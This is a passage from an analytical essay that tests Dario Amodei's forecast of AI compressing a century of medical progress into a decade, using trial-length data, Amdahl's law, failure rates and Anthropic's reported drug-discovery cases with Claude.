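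Powerful AI would increase the supply of talent by running as millions of fast copies. Since most major discoveries don't depend on one another, the copies could pursue many at the same time. Amodei stresses that he means a "virtual biologist", not software for analysing data. It would choose the question, design the experiment and tell robots or people how to run it, much as a professor directs graduate students. He cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as a proof of principle, though he concedes that it is a narrow tool.

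Some of this evidence has other explanations. Scientists who make one big discovery get more money and better students, which would help them make another even if talent were common. Amodei also mentions discoveries, such as mRNA vaccines, that were delayed for years because other scientists would not support them. More talent would not necessarily solve that problem, and scientists might also resist an unfashionable idea from an AI.

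The CRISPR example is also weaker than it looks. When Japanese researchers found its odd repeated sequences in 1987, nobody had yet sequenced the complete genome of any bacterium. Biologists didn't work out what the sequences did until around 2005, when they could match parts of them to the genomes of viruses. They then needed experiments to confirm the idea and to find the protein that does the cutting. Even a brilliant AI in 1990 could not have read genomes that nobody had sequenced. It might have saved several of the 25 years, but probably not most of them.

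So it is reasonable to expect many more discoveries from powerful AI, but the argument doesn't show why the speedup would be tenfold rather than threefold or thirtyfold, and Amodei calls the figure a guess.

### The limits Amodei accepts

The essay also contains a list of things that more intelligence can't easily overcome:

- Cells, animals and chemical reactions take their own time, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
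- Some data are missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories, for example, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very capable AI could predict them only slightly better than people can.
- Human institutions impose constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits.
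- Nobody can break the laws of physics.

Amodei expects slow experiments, missing data and complexity to hold biology back most, with human institutions becoming important once trials begin. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty, a writer at the science publisher Asimov Press, argues that Amodei passes too quickly over laboratory work. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Even *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose purpose is unknown. When scientists deleted one important gene, *Akt1*, in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns, while the rest survived and seemed normal.

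Amodei thinks AI would find ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by developing cell tests to replace animal tests. But he accepts that some delay will always remain, because a chain of experiments has a minimum length however clever the people running it, so he doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year. There is no obvious limit to how many chains can run at the same time, though, so he is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years.

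Drug development has the same structure, and there the minimum length is much easier to estimate.

### How long drugs take and how often they fail

Most recent studies put the typical time in trials at seven to eight years. Four of them cover particular groups of drugs: *Breast cancer drugs*, *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* (an orphan drug is one for a rare disease) and *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*. IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, gives a higher figure for the industry as a whole. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive in Applied Clinical Trials, gives the trend.

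| Drugs | Period measured | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs other than for breast cancer | Permission to start trials to US approval | 6.9 years |
| Breast cancer drugs | Permission to start trials to US approval | 7.8 years |
| Rare-disease drugs | First trial to application for approval | 7.2 years |
| Infectious-disease medicines in Europe | Clinical development | 7.3 years |
| Biologics (drugs made from living cells) from US start-ups | Start of phase 1 to US approval | 7.9 years |
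| Whole industry, 2025 | Clinical development from end to end | 10 years |

Less is known about the years before trials. The start-ups took a median of 5.1 years to get from first financing to phase 1, but the study covers only nine companies, and they varied widely.

The industry figure fell from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024, then rose to 10 in 2025, so drug development as a whole was not getting faster. Recruiting patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9 a year earlier. The idle time between trials also grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). These delays depend little on how fast a tumour grows or a drug acts, so they are among the easier ones for AI to reduce.

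Most drugs that enter trials never reach patients. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which uses data from 2014 to 2023, puts the success rate at 47% in phase 1, 28% in phase 2, 55% in phase 3 and 92% in regulatory review. At those rates, of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1, 47 reach phase 2, 13 reach phase 3 and about seven get approval. The overall rate of 6.7% was the lowest Norstella had recorded.

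Drugs have failed at similar rates since the 1960s. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six decades of published figures and found that 80% to 91% of drugs entering trials failed. It attributes 77% of the failures to biology, meaning that a drug was unsafe, didn't work or behaved badly in the body, and the rest to commercial or undisclosed reasons. Some of the researchers belong to groups that campaign against animal testing or to firms that sell alternatives, so they have an interest in showing that animal tests predict poorly. But the failure rates they report are close to those from other sources.

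These failures are a problem for the forecast, but also an opportunity, because AI that could predict which drugs would work in people would increase the number of new treatments without shortening any trial. The early signs are mixed. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that small companies' AI-enabled programmes have done better than comparable ones in phase 1 but no better in phase 2.

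### When only part of the work gets faster

Speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole by much less. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, gives the example of a three-hour grocery trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour. The trip now takes 72 minutes, which makes it 2.5 times as fast.

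The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. For the shopping trip, p is two-thirds and s is 10.

Take a drug that needs five years of work before trials and seven years of trials and review, close to the medians for most of the groups above. Suppose AI makes the first five years ten times faster and doesn't change the rest. Then p is 5/12, or about 0.42, and s is again 10. The formula gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.583 + 0.042), or 1.6. The first five years shrink to six months, and the whole process falls from 12 years to 7.5.

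Even if AI finished the early work instantly, the speed-up would rise only to 1.7. Developing a single drug ten times faster would mean getting it from idea to approval in 1.2 years. If the work before trials took six months, about eight months would remain for everything else. A typical drug would then have to match the fastest Covid-19 vaccines, which spent eight months in clinical development, the shortest time among the 81 cases in *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*.

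### How many treatments would have to arrive

A century of medical progress could still fit into ten years if each drug took years to develop but far more drugs arrived each year. Amodei relies heavily on this possibility when he writes of "massive parallelization".

But developing the first wave of new drugs will take up part of the decade. Suppose powerful AI exists today and new projects take 7.5 years, as in the example. During those 7.5 years, treatments from older projects keep arriving at the old rate, which gives 7.5 years' worth of progress. To reach a hundred years' worth within the decade, the remaining 2.5 years must deliver 92.5 years' worth, which is 37 times the old yearly rate.

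With shorter trials, each drug arrives sooner and more of the decade is left for the rest. If trials and review take 3.5 years, a new drug takes four years in total, and the last six years must deliver 96 years' worth of progress, or 16 times the old rate.

| Trials and review | Total time for a new drug | Speed-up for one drug | Yearly rate needed for the rest of the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 7.5 years | 1.6 times | 37 times the old rate |
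| 3.5 years | 4 years | 3 times | 16 times the old rate |
| 1 year | 1.5 years | 8 times | 12 times the old rate |

The IQVIA Institute counted 79 new drugs launched somewhere in the world in 2025 and expects 70 to 80 a year for the next five years. At 75 a year, a century would produce 7,500 drugs. To launch that many in ten years, companies would have to reach about 2,800 launches a year at the end of the decade if trials take seven years, or about 1,200 if trials take half as long.

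These calculations rest on several assumptions:

- Researchers have powerful AI on the first day of the decade and put it to full use at once.
- Every new drug represents the same amount of progress.
- Drugs already in development arrive at the old rate. If faster trials helped them too, the figure of 16 would fall to about 15.
- The higher rate begins as soon as the first new drugs are ready. If it built up gradually, it would have to reach a higher peak.
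- The world has enough patients, doctors, factories and money for all the extra trials.

Most of these favour the forecast, and so does the choice of seven years. If trials and review took ten years (IQVIA's figure for 2025), a drug started today would arrive after 10.5 years. None of the new work would reach patients within the decade, however many projects ran in parallel.

Ten times as many new treatments a year would be an extraordinary result, even if the first decade fell short of a century's progress. With seven-year trials, that decade would bring 32.5 years' worth of progress (7.5 years at the old rate, then 2.5 years at ten times that rate). With trials half as long, it would bring 64. The delay before the first treatments from faster research arrive happens only once, so the second decade would bring a full century's progress in either case.

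Better success rates could provide much of the increase. At a success rate of 6.7%, companies need to start about 1,100 drugs in phase 1 each year to get 75 approvals. If all of them worked, there would be 15 times as many approvals, almost the 16 in the middle row of the table. Nobody expects that, and it would also mean testing nearly eight times as many drugs in phase 3, where trials are largest. But even a 20% success rate would triple the number of new drugs from the same number of starts. A partial gain from fewer failed trials seems likelier than a 16-fold or 37-fold increase in the number of trials.

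Progress is also hard to speed up because treatments build on one another, which a count of drugs leaves out. In the early 1960s, nearly all children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia died of it; today about nine in ten survive in rich countries. Doctors achieved this largely by testing new combinations of existing drugs in a long series of trials, each building on the best result of the one before. If each round of development takes 12 years, a century has room for about eight. A decade has room for one round of 7.5 years or two of four years, and running a thousand projects at once doesn't add another. Amodei expects a new treatment to need only "a few tries", but a few tries fit into ten years only if trials become very short.

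### How far trials can shrink

Amodei thinks clinical trials can speed up, because much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. The statistics support him, since an effect half as large generally takes four times as many patients to detect. Suppose half of all patients with some disease die within a year, and a new drug lowers that to 48%. A trial would need about 26,000 patients to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If the drug lowered deaths to 5%, about 30 patients would be enough, although regulators would want to see many more to be satisfied that it was safe.

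Imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, is the standard example. Doctors gave it to the first patient in June 1998. In an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took the higher doses after the usual treatment had failed. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in May 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it and before the phase 3 trial had finished. More recently, adagrasib, a lung cancer drug, went from its first trial to a marketing application in 2.9 years, according to *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*.

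Each of these drugs blocks a single faulty protein that drives the cancer, an advantage few other drugs share. Transformer, a publication about AI, noted in August 2026 that nobody can trace most cancers, heart disease or Alzheimer's to one molecule in this way. Imatinib also took decades of work before 1998. Biologists first saw the abnormal chromosome behind the disease in 1960, then had to trace it to a protein and find a molecule to block it. That supports Amodei's case, since nearly all the delay came before the trials, in the kind of work he expects AI to do. But it also shows that people may need to know a lot about a disease before a trial can be quick.

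The Covid-19 vaccines were faster still, spending eight months in clinical development compared with a median of 7.3 years for infectious-disease medicines. Companies overlapped trial phases they would normally run one after another and began making doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments took on much of the financial risk. Amodei thinks even this was too slow and that about two months might have been enough.

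Companies could overlap phases for other drugs if someone paid for the failures. But the pandemic also sped up the trials. In the Pfizer and BioNTech trial, which had about 44,000 volunteers, the virus was so common that 170 of them caught Covid-19 within a few months. Only eight of those had received the vaccine. In a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's, researchers might wait years for enough people to fall ill.

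Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, makes this objection in Transformer. A trial that asks whether patients stay free of cancer for five years has to last at least that long, however good the drug is. She is right about trials of that kind, but imatinib's early trials measured blood counts, which changed within weeks. The speed of trials therefore depends heavily on whether researchers can find early signs, or biomarkers, that reliably predict how patients will fare later. Both she and Amodei want better ones. But as Transformer points out, AI would need data from human trials to validate new biomarkers, and those trials still run at today's speed.

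Amodei and Teslo disagree more about the rules. In a later essay on policy, Amodei asked regulators to avoid "excessive skepticism" towards drugs that work strikingly well. Teslo would prefer more and faster early trials. Existing schemes to speed up drug development suggest that easier rules alone don't save much time. Among 72 rare-disease drugs approved in the United States between 2020 and 2023, those with fast-track or breakthrough status, two forms of special help from the regulator, took a median of 7.2 years to reach an application for approval, compared with 8.2 years for the others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the rules may not account for the whole one-year difference.

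Halving the usual time looks achievable for drugs with large effects. If three successive trials each took 16 months to fill, recruitment alone would take about four years, and smaller trials with better recruitment could save much of that. Getting most drugs through in eight months or a year would be harder, because it would require early signs that doctors trust for diseases in which they have few or none today.

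### Data that nobody has collected

In 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The ability to prove unsolved theorems is part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI, so these proofs are good evidence that AI is gaining the kind of intelligence he had in mind. They are weaker evidence about medicine, because a proof needs no experiments on living things. In the formula, p is close to 1 for mathematics because thinking takes up nearly all the time and a computer can check the result.

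AlphaFold had a similar advantage. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a large, tidy collection of protein structures that biologists had spent about fifty years working out. AlphaFold's designers knew exactly what kind of answer they wanted, and laboratories already had ways to check it. Transformer contrasts this with cancer, which has no comparable data bank. Scientists can't follow one tumour cell as it becomes resistant to a drug, because measuring what is inside a cell kills it. Cells in a dish are easier to watch, but they leave out the rest of the body. Old records help little because researchers often kept them in notebooks or obsolete formats and never wrote down details that later mattered.

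McCarty raises the same problem about the cell itself. Many biologists hope to build a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many laboratory experiments. But they can't yet even predict whether a gene from a plant will produce a working protein in *E. coli*, so they would first need to run a great many experiments to train the model.

AI could run those experiments itself. Amodei's virtual biologist would control robots, which could work day and night and record everything in a consistent form. Robots already test hundreds of tissue samples in parallel, and *Transformer* quotes an investor who prefers biotechnology companies that have found a new way to create missing data. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI could also choose experiments that teach it more.

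Money shouldn't be a serious obstacle in molecular research. McCarty estimates that DNA costs about $0.10 a letter to make, so the gene for a protein of 1,000 amino acids costs about $300. A million such genes would cost $300 million, less than half of one per cent of what Anthropic raised at its listing.

Robots may be harder to provide. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still do poorly at much of biology, where researchers constantly make small decisions based on faint signals. McCarty quotes the scientist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To catch such a problem, an automated laboratory would need to detect an oily film that nobody had programmed it to look for.

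Better robots could solve that problem, and AI may help people build them. They would help much less with data that take time to appear. A laboratory can test a million proteins at once, but finding out whether a drug lengthens a monkey's life would take as long with a million monkeys as with a hundred. The reply therefore works well for molecules and cells, fairly well for short-lived animals, and poorly for ageing and slow human diseases such as Alzheimer's, which Amodei lists among the diseases that will be "relics".

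### Whether ideas get harder to find

Ten times as much talent produces ten times as many discoveries only if each discovery takes about as much effort as before. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues argued in 2020 that each new discovery usually takes more. They found, for example, that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

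Drug development has a worse record. According to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has halved about every nine years since 1950, falling about 80-fold. In 2012 Jack Scannell and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards because Moore's law is the rule that chips keep getting rapidly better. If the trend continued for another century, a new drug would cost roughly 2,000 times as much as it does now.

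How much this matters for the forecast depends on the cause. If drugs become more expensive because researchers have already found the easy ones, AI will run into the same problem ten times sooner. If the cause is growing bureaucracy or timid choices by companies, a fast decade might avoid most of the problem. Scannell and his colleagues blamed both kinds of cause. A new drug has to be better than the good, cheap ones already on the market, which gets harder with every success. But they also pointed to regulators who had become more cautious.

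Some evidence suggests that researchers have neglected promising ideas, not just used them up. *The clinical trials puzzle* finds that the number of new drugs entering the trials it covers fell by about two-thirds between the early 2000s and the following decade. Only about a quarter of the new drugs in that later decade acted on a protein that no earlier drug had targeted. Companies seem to concentrate on familiar proteins. An AI good at judging unfamiliar ones could help, if someone was willing to pay for the trials.

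If ideas do get harder to find, that counts more against the claim about cures than against the claim that AI will compress a century of progress into ten years. The harder the remaining discoveries are, the less people would have achieved in a century without AI. That makes a century's progress easier for AI to match in ten years, but it doesn't make Alzheimer's any easier to cure.

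## What laboratories using Claude have reported

The press accounts of Amodei's speech describe no research that Claude had sped up, but Anthropic had published several cases three weeks earlier. *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), dated 27 October, covers Anthropic's work with six drug developers and its own first attempts to find drugs.

The partners report large time savings on particular tasks, such as checking manufacturing records, and some promising results in cells. None of this yet shows a treatment reaching patients sooner.

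Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, so they are better evidence of what Claude can do than of what it usually does. A laboratory that tried Claude for a month and gave up would probably not appear in such a report. The partners have their own interests too, since a young drug company has to impress investors.

### Claude Science and its customers

Anthropic launched Claude Science, its product for researchers, on 30 June 2026. It combines more than 60 scientific databases and computing tools, according to *Researchers say Anthropic’s release of Claude Science will help* (Poltorak, 2026). A scientist can ask it to screen for a promising drug compound, for example, and it will choose and run the analysis itself (MedCity News, 2026).

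Its predecessor, Claude for Life Sciences, came out in October 2025. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) reports its score on a test of understanding laboratory instructions as 0.83, compared with 0.79 for people. The lead is small, and following instructions at the bench is harder than answering questions about them.

Large organisations have signed up quickly. Bristol Myers Squibb agreed in May 2026 to give Claude to more than 30,000 employees, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk chose Claude Science in September. Novo Nordisk also has a deal with OpenAI. The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation, told Fortune (2026) that it wanted to use AI agents for specific jobs, such as data analysis that can take months. These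 deals show that people who run laboratories expect Claude to be useful, but most were too recent to have affected how long it takes to develop a drug.

### The six partnerships

华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), a Chinese financial news site, summarises all six cases in the October report. The table's last column matches each case to the four fields Amodei named at Nasdaq.

| Partner | Claude's task | Compared with | Number | Reported result | Field |
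|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | Redesign part of a CAR-T cancer therapy | The standard version of that part | One design | About 10 times as many receptors on immune cells | Drug design |
| Divergence Labs | Design antibodies for food allergy | An existing drug | About 35,000 designs | 23 working candidates, three of them better than the drug | Drug design |
| BigHat Biosciences | Help improve candidate molecules | Earlier versions of the molecules | About 1,010 variants | Tighter binding, more stability, less clumping | Drug design |
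| Enveda | Check manufacturing records | Human reviewers | One set of 1,061 pages | 89% less time and seven extra problems found | Trial administration |
| The Column Group | Assess possible drug targets | Nothing | 45 pairs of target and disease | Assessments complete, accuracy unknown | Closest to drug design |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Analyse plans for early trials | An executive's estimate of the usual time | One example | A first analysis from one prompt instead of days of work | Trial administration |

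None of the six cases is about cancer genetics, although two of the partners are working on cancer treatments. None is mainly about protein folding, though a separate study Anthropic published in August comes close. None of the reported results concerns Alzheimer's, heart disease or mental illness, three of the four conditions Amodei said would soon be relics.

### Designing molecules

CAR-T immune-cell therapy works mainly against blood cancers, and Generate Biomedicines wants to extend it to solid tumours. Six of its scientists used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to propose new versions of an important stretch of the therapy's genetic instructions. One version was about 70% shorter than the standard one. In laboratory tests, immune cells carrying it made about ten times as many receptors, killed tumour cells more effectively and stayed active longer.

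That doesn't make the therapy ten times better, because in a patient the cells would also have to get inside the tumour and spare healthy tissue that carries the same marker, which extra receptors could make harder. The result also measures the quality of a design, not how much time Claude saved.

Divergence Labs is working on food allergy. In an allergic person, an antibody called IgE sits on immune cells and sets off the reaction. Divergence wants to remove IgE from those cells completely, as well as clear what is loose in the blood. Claude turned that aim into a detailed plan and then, working almost alone, produced about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month. Early screening found candidates for the drug's two working parts: three that bind IgE and 20 that pull it off the cells. Three of the 20 pulled IgE off better than the standard drug.

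The number of designs is the least informative figure, although it made the headline of Webindia123's *Anthropic uses Claude to generate 35,000 antibody designs for food allergy treatment* (2026). A computer can produce designs easily, and 350,000 of them with the same 23 successes would have been no more useful. Divergence still has to combine the two parts into one molecule that is safe and can be manufactured.

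BigHat Biosciences tried to improve molecules it already had, testing about 1,010 variants in ten weeks. Partway through, Claude and the researchers went back to the raw data and changed the experiments and the way they scored the results. The best variant bound its target more than ten times as tightly as the original. A molecule aimed at cancer cells withstood temperatures 18°C higher, and a third clumped together more than 100 times as slowly. Stability and clumping matter because a drug that falls apart or forms lumps in the vial is useless however well it binds.

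It is hard to tell how much Claude contributed to this. BigHat's business combines AI with an automated laboratory, so it would probably have improved its molecules without Claude. To find out what Claude added, BigHat would have to run a similar project without it and compare the two.

### Checking and writing documents

Manufacturing chemists at Enveda, a biotechnology company, had been spending up to 75% of their time on documents, so the company built a checker that uses Claude to look for problems in them. Health Data Management's *Enveda urges drug developers to reuse its AI manufacturing-record checker* (2026) describes a test of the checker on 1,061 pages about making a drug for a phase 2 trial.

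Four Enveda reviewers and some outside consultants checked the same pages. A member of the quality team then judged which findings an auditor would probably raise. Over several runs, the software found all 11 actionable problems the people had found. In one timed run, it also flagged seven relevant problems they had missed. That run took just under three hours, including the time people spent checking its findings, compared with almost 26 hours for the four reviewers.

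The checker was therefore about nine times as fast on this one set of records. It might do worse on other companies' forms. It also misread a handwritten note, although it marked the note for a person to verify. It found the 11 problems "over several runs", so if no single run found them all, a company that ran the checker only once could miss some.

Enveda saved much more labour than calendar time. If 26 hours was the reviewers' combined total, each spent six and a half hours, and they could have finished within a day by working at the same time. Claude would then have saved about three days of one person's work but less than a day of waiting. Finding the seven extra problems may be worth more than the hours saved, because a manufacturing fault found late can delay a trial.

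Claude also drafted two regulatory documents for Enveda. One took four hours, while people usually take about three months. These figures may not be comparable, since the three months normally include waiting for colleagues and several rounds of corrections. Claude's drafts need corrections too. In an investigator's brochure, which tells the doctors running a trial what is known about the drug, Enveda's reviewers found a unit conversion error and fixed it before the document went to the Food and Drug Administration. Such an error can make a dose wrong by a factor of a thousand, so it isn't safe to skip the review.

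According to Constantin, the founders similarly wrote in their letter to investors that Anthropic's work can cut the time to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". They may have been referring to Novo Nordisk, since Buntz reported a year earlier that the company had used Claude to cut the time its study documentation took from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. The founders also cite work with the World Health Organization.

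Going from ten weeks to ten minutes is a ten-thousandfold speed-up, far more than Amodei forecasts for medicine. But if it ended each of three successive trials ten weeks earlier, a drug that takes twelve years would arrive only about seven months sooner. Patients would still be glad of those seven months, which would come from speeding up what is essentially office work.

Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, was more cautious about clinical trials in October 2025 than Amodei was at Nasdaq. According to Dataconomy, he said AI could not shorten the trials themselves. The two may not disagree if Kauderer-Abrams meant the time doctors must spend following patients and Amodei meant the rest of the process.

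### Choosing targets and planning trials

The Column Group, an investor in drug companies, is using Claude much earlier in the process. It hopes that cheaper and faster drug discovery will persuade investors to back riskier ideas, and it is setting up a company called Pleiades in which small teams would run many difficult projects. The first tool Pleiades has built with Claude evaluates whether a protein is worth pursuing as a target for a given disease, and it has assessed 45 protein-disease pairs.

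This looks like the least impressive of the six cases because it has no comparison and no result. It could still matter most for the forecast, because a better choice of targets could mean fewer failures in phase 2. Pleiades will need years to find out whether Claude chose well. It could test the tool on old projects whose outcomes are known, but Claude may have read about those outcomes in training.

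Bristol Myers Squibb uses Claude to analyse plans for early trials and estimate their chances of success. Michael Pourdehnad, who leads early clinical development there, says a single prompt produced a complete first analysis of the options for developing a drug, which would usually take people several days. He is an expert, but he is describing one occasion. He would also need to know whether Claude's estimates are accurate, because a quick but overconfident estimate could lead a company to run a trial that wastes three years. The two companies plan to look at success rates in early development from 2027.

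### The protein study

*How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) describes Anthropic's best-documented work in biology. Anthropic asked two versions of Claude, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, to design minibinders, which are small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target. This task resembles an early step in drug design and depends on predicting how proteins fold, the first of the fields in Amodei's speech.

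Anthropic gave Claude detailed instructions, access to scientific papers and enough computing power to run specialist design programs built by other researchers. Claude then worked alone. It decided where on each target the protein should attach, generated possible structures, improved them over several rounds and picked 30 designs per target in each run. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

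Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound their targets, and Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic left out a sixteenth because the laboratory results were inconclusive. When Claude worked on all the targets together for 48 hours, 22.6% of Opus's designs and 26.7% of Mythos Preview's succeeded. Mythos Preview's rate was 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. Anthropic puts the usual rate in such projects at 10% to 15%.

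Adaptyv had run a public design competition for one of the targets, RBX1. For that target, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the competition entries. An average over all entrants is easy to beat, but Claude's top design also bound more tightly than the winning design out of 245.

Anthropic could not fully explain why the failures were uneven. None of 90 designs was confirmed to bind maltose-binding protein, a large bacterial protein whose smooth surface offers little to hold on to. Opus succeeded against TNFα, the target of the arthritis drug Humira, but the generally stronger Mythos Preview did not. Anthropic also points out that minibinders are not a standard type of drug, and that a tight binder is only the first step towards developing a drug.

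Outside scientists have argued about who deserves the credit. In *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, Horsman (2026) praises Anthropic for releasing its data but stresses that existing specialist programs did the designing. Claude chose and combined them, following a very long prompt that explained how to run such a project. Horsman thinks the real advance is that people who aren't protein designers can now design proteins using ordinary language. In *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, Wilke (2026) quotes Adaptyv's finding that cells could produce 95% of the proteins, which matches the best rate in a competition with hundreds of expert designers. His subtitle calls the work "a small step" towards curing all disease in ten years.

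Horsman's objection doesn't weaken the result much, since a biologist who gets a working protein won't mind which program designed it. A bigger weakness is that nobody compared Claude with an expert given the same programs, budget and deadline, who might have done as well or better. Claude had far more computing power than most designers can afford, up to $10,000 worth per target when it worked on targets one at a time.

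Anthropic has since used an internal version of Claude to speed up programs that predict or design biological molecules. *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude rewrote more than 30 of these programs in just under four weeks, making them about four times as fast on average. Biologists use these programs, but the speed-up reduces only the computing time.

Those hours are often a small part of the total, as in a second protein project. Citrini, an investment research firm, wanted to see whether people who normally study shares could design a useful protein. The firm's account, *Citrini Therapeutics* (2026), describes prompting Claude at Anthropic's offices on 11 August and finding the designs nearly ready the next morning. Claude had used more than 300 sub-agents, or helper copies, overnight. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion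 neurotoxins* (2026) reports that outside laboratories tested 211 designs. The results came out on 20 October, ten weeks after Claude's night of design work.

### One sample, several clocks

The August report includes a smaller chemistry experiment, which shows how much a claimed time saving can depend on what Claude is compared with. After making a compound, chemists have to confirm its identity and purity. Anthropic gave Claude the raw files that a contract laboratory's instruments had produced for one sample. Claude processed both sets of files at once, taking 23 minutes for one and 19 for the other, and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

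Anthropic says this work usually takes a chemist between half an hour and an hour, which would make Claude perhaps twice as fast. But the laboratory's records show only about two minutes of hands-on work for one of the two measurements, so Claude took over ten times as long on that part. Claude would be more than 200 times as fast if compared with the four days between the first measurement and the laboratory's finished report, but that delay was mostly because other work was waiting.

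All three comparisons are accurate, and a company could advertise any of them. The four days matter most to a chemist who can't continue until the report arrives, while the minutes of work matter most to a laboratory deciding how many people to employ. Claude at first reported that four peaks in the data had disappeared when only two had, but it caught the error when it checked its work.

### Anthropic's own drugs

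Anthropic announced at the launch of Claude Science that it would look for drugs itself. The Decoder reports that the company wanted to work on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, and to use that work to learn how to build better tools. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026) reports that it also offered grants for research on rare diseases. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that Kauderer-Abrams later confirmed the company had a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area.

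The company has also bought expertise. A source told Muppidi and Palazzolo that it paid roughly $400 million for Coefficient Bio, a start-up building AI to plan drug research and deal with regulators. It made a much smaller purchase, Mithril Medicine, which has produced the more interesting result so far.

Mithril had one employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger, and was working on two rare forms of muscular dystrophy that affect children. Tranbarger used Claude to manage contracts, deliveries and experiments with 11 outside laboratories. In less than 18 months he took a possible treatment for one of the diseases from an idea to tests in mice, with encouraging early results. He now works at Anthropic, which thinks a trial in people could begin in late 2028 at the earliest.

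If the mouse results came shortly before the October report, Tranbarger started in about spring 2025, and the first patient would receive the treatment about three and a half years later. The nine biotechnology start-ups in the previous section took a median of 5.1 years from their first financing to phase 1. On that rough comparison, Mithril would be about 1.4 times as fast, if nothing goes wrong in the next two years. The comparison could understate Mithril's speed advantage, since start-ups often have the idea before the money, but it could also overstate it, since an inherited disease can offer a clearer target than most.

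The more notable fact is that one person did it. If many scientists could run a drug project nearly alone, the world could afford far more projects, and Amodei's forecast depends on that at least as much as on faster projects. This case bears on the forecast more directly than any of the paperwork examples, but one founder's success is slim evidence that others could do the same, and results in mice have misled drug developers many times.

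Anthropic has also claimed a discovery in basic biology. Turner quotes the letter in which the founders say Claude found "a molecular machine" that might become a new biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". They probably mean an enzyme system that Anthropic announced on 23 September, which has repeated sequences like those of CRISPR.

If so, the comparison with CRISPR justifies both excitement and patience. Amodei's compressed century includes ten discoveries as important as CRISPR, and this looks like the right kind of discovery. But CRISPR took decades to become a tool, and many natural enzymes never do. The discovery will count towards the ten if laboratories elsewhere are using it in a few years.

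### Controlled tests

None of these cases compares similar projects randomly assigned to proceed with or without Claude. The research group Active Site did run a randomised trial of AI in a biology laboratory in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had little experience. Participants attempted a series of standard virology procedures. Some could use leading AI models, while the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core procedures, compared with about 7% of the others, so AI gave no detectable advantage. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain the difference.

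This result is weak evidence about how much Claude helps experts now. The participants were beginners, the models were more than a year older than the best ones today, and much of the difficulty lay in handling cells and liquids. It is still a useful warning, because AI models were already doing very well on written biology tests by then. Kauderer-Abrams allowed for a similar gap between written and laboratory work when he told Tech Brew (*Anthropic's new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process*, 2025) that having Claude run laboratory experiments was "a bit further out".

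There are only estimates of how much AI could speed up the development of a whole drug. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, thinks new AI models could cut development from twelve years to seven or eight and raise the success rate from 8% to 16%, The Decoder reports. Each drug would then be developed about 1.6 times as fast, and the same number of trials would yield twice as many approvals. That would be a huge improvement for the industry, but well short of the tenfold speedup Amodei forecast.

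A large drug company could test such an estimate by giving Claude to half of its new projects, chosen at random, and comparing how many in each half reached phase 1 within three years and how many later succeeded in phase 2. Managers might hate to make the other half wait, but they make patients in trials wait for the same reason, and the result would be more useful than many more success stories.

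## Clinical trials of drugs designed with AI

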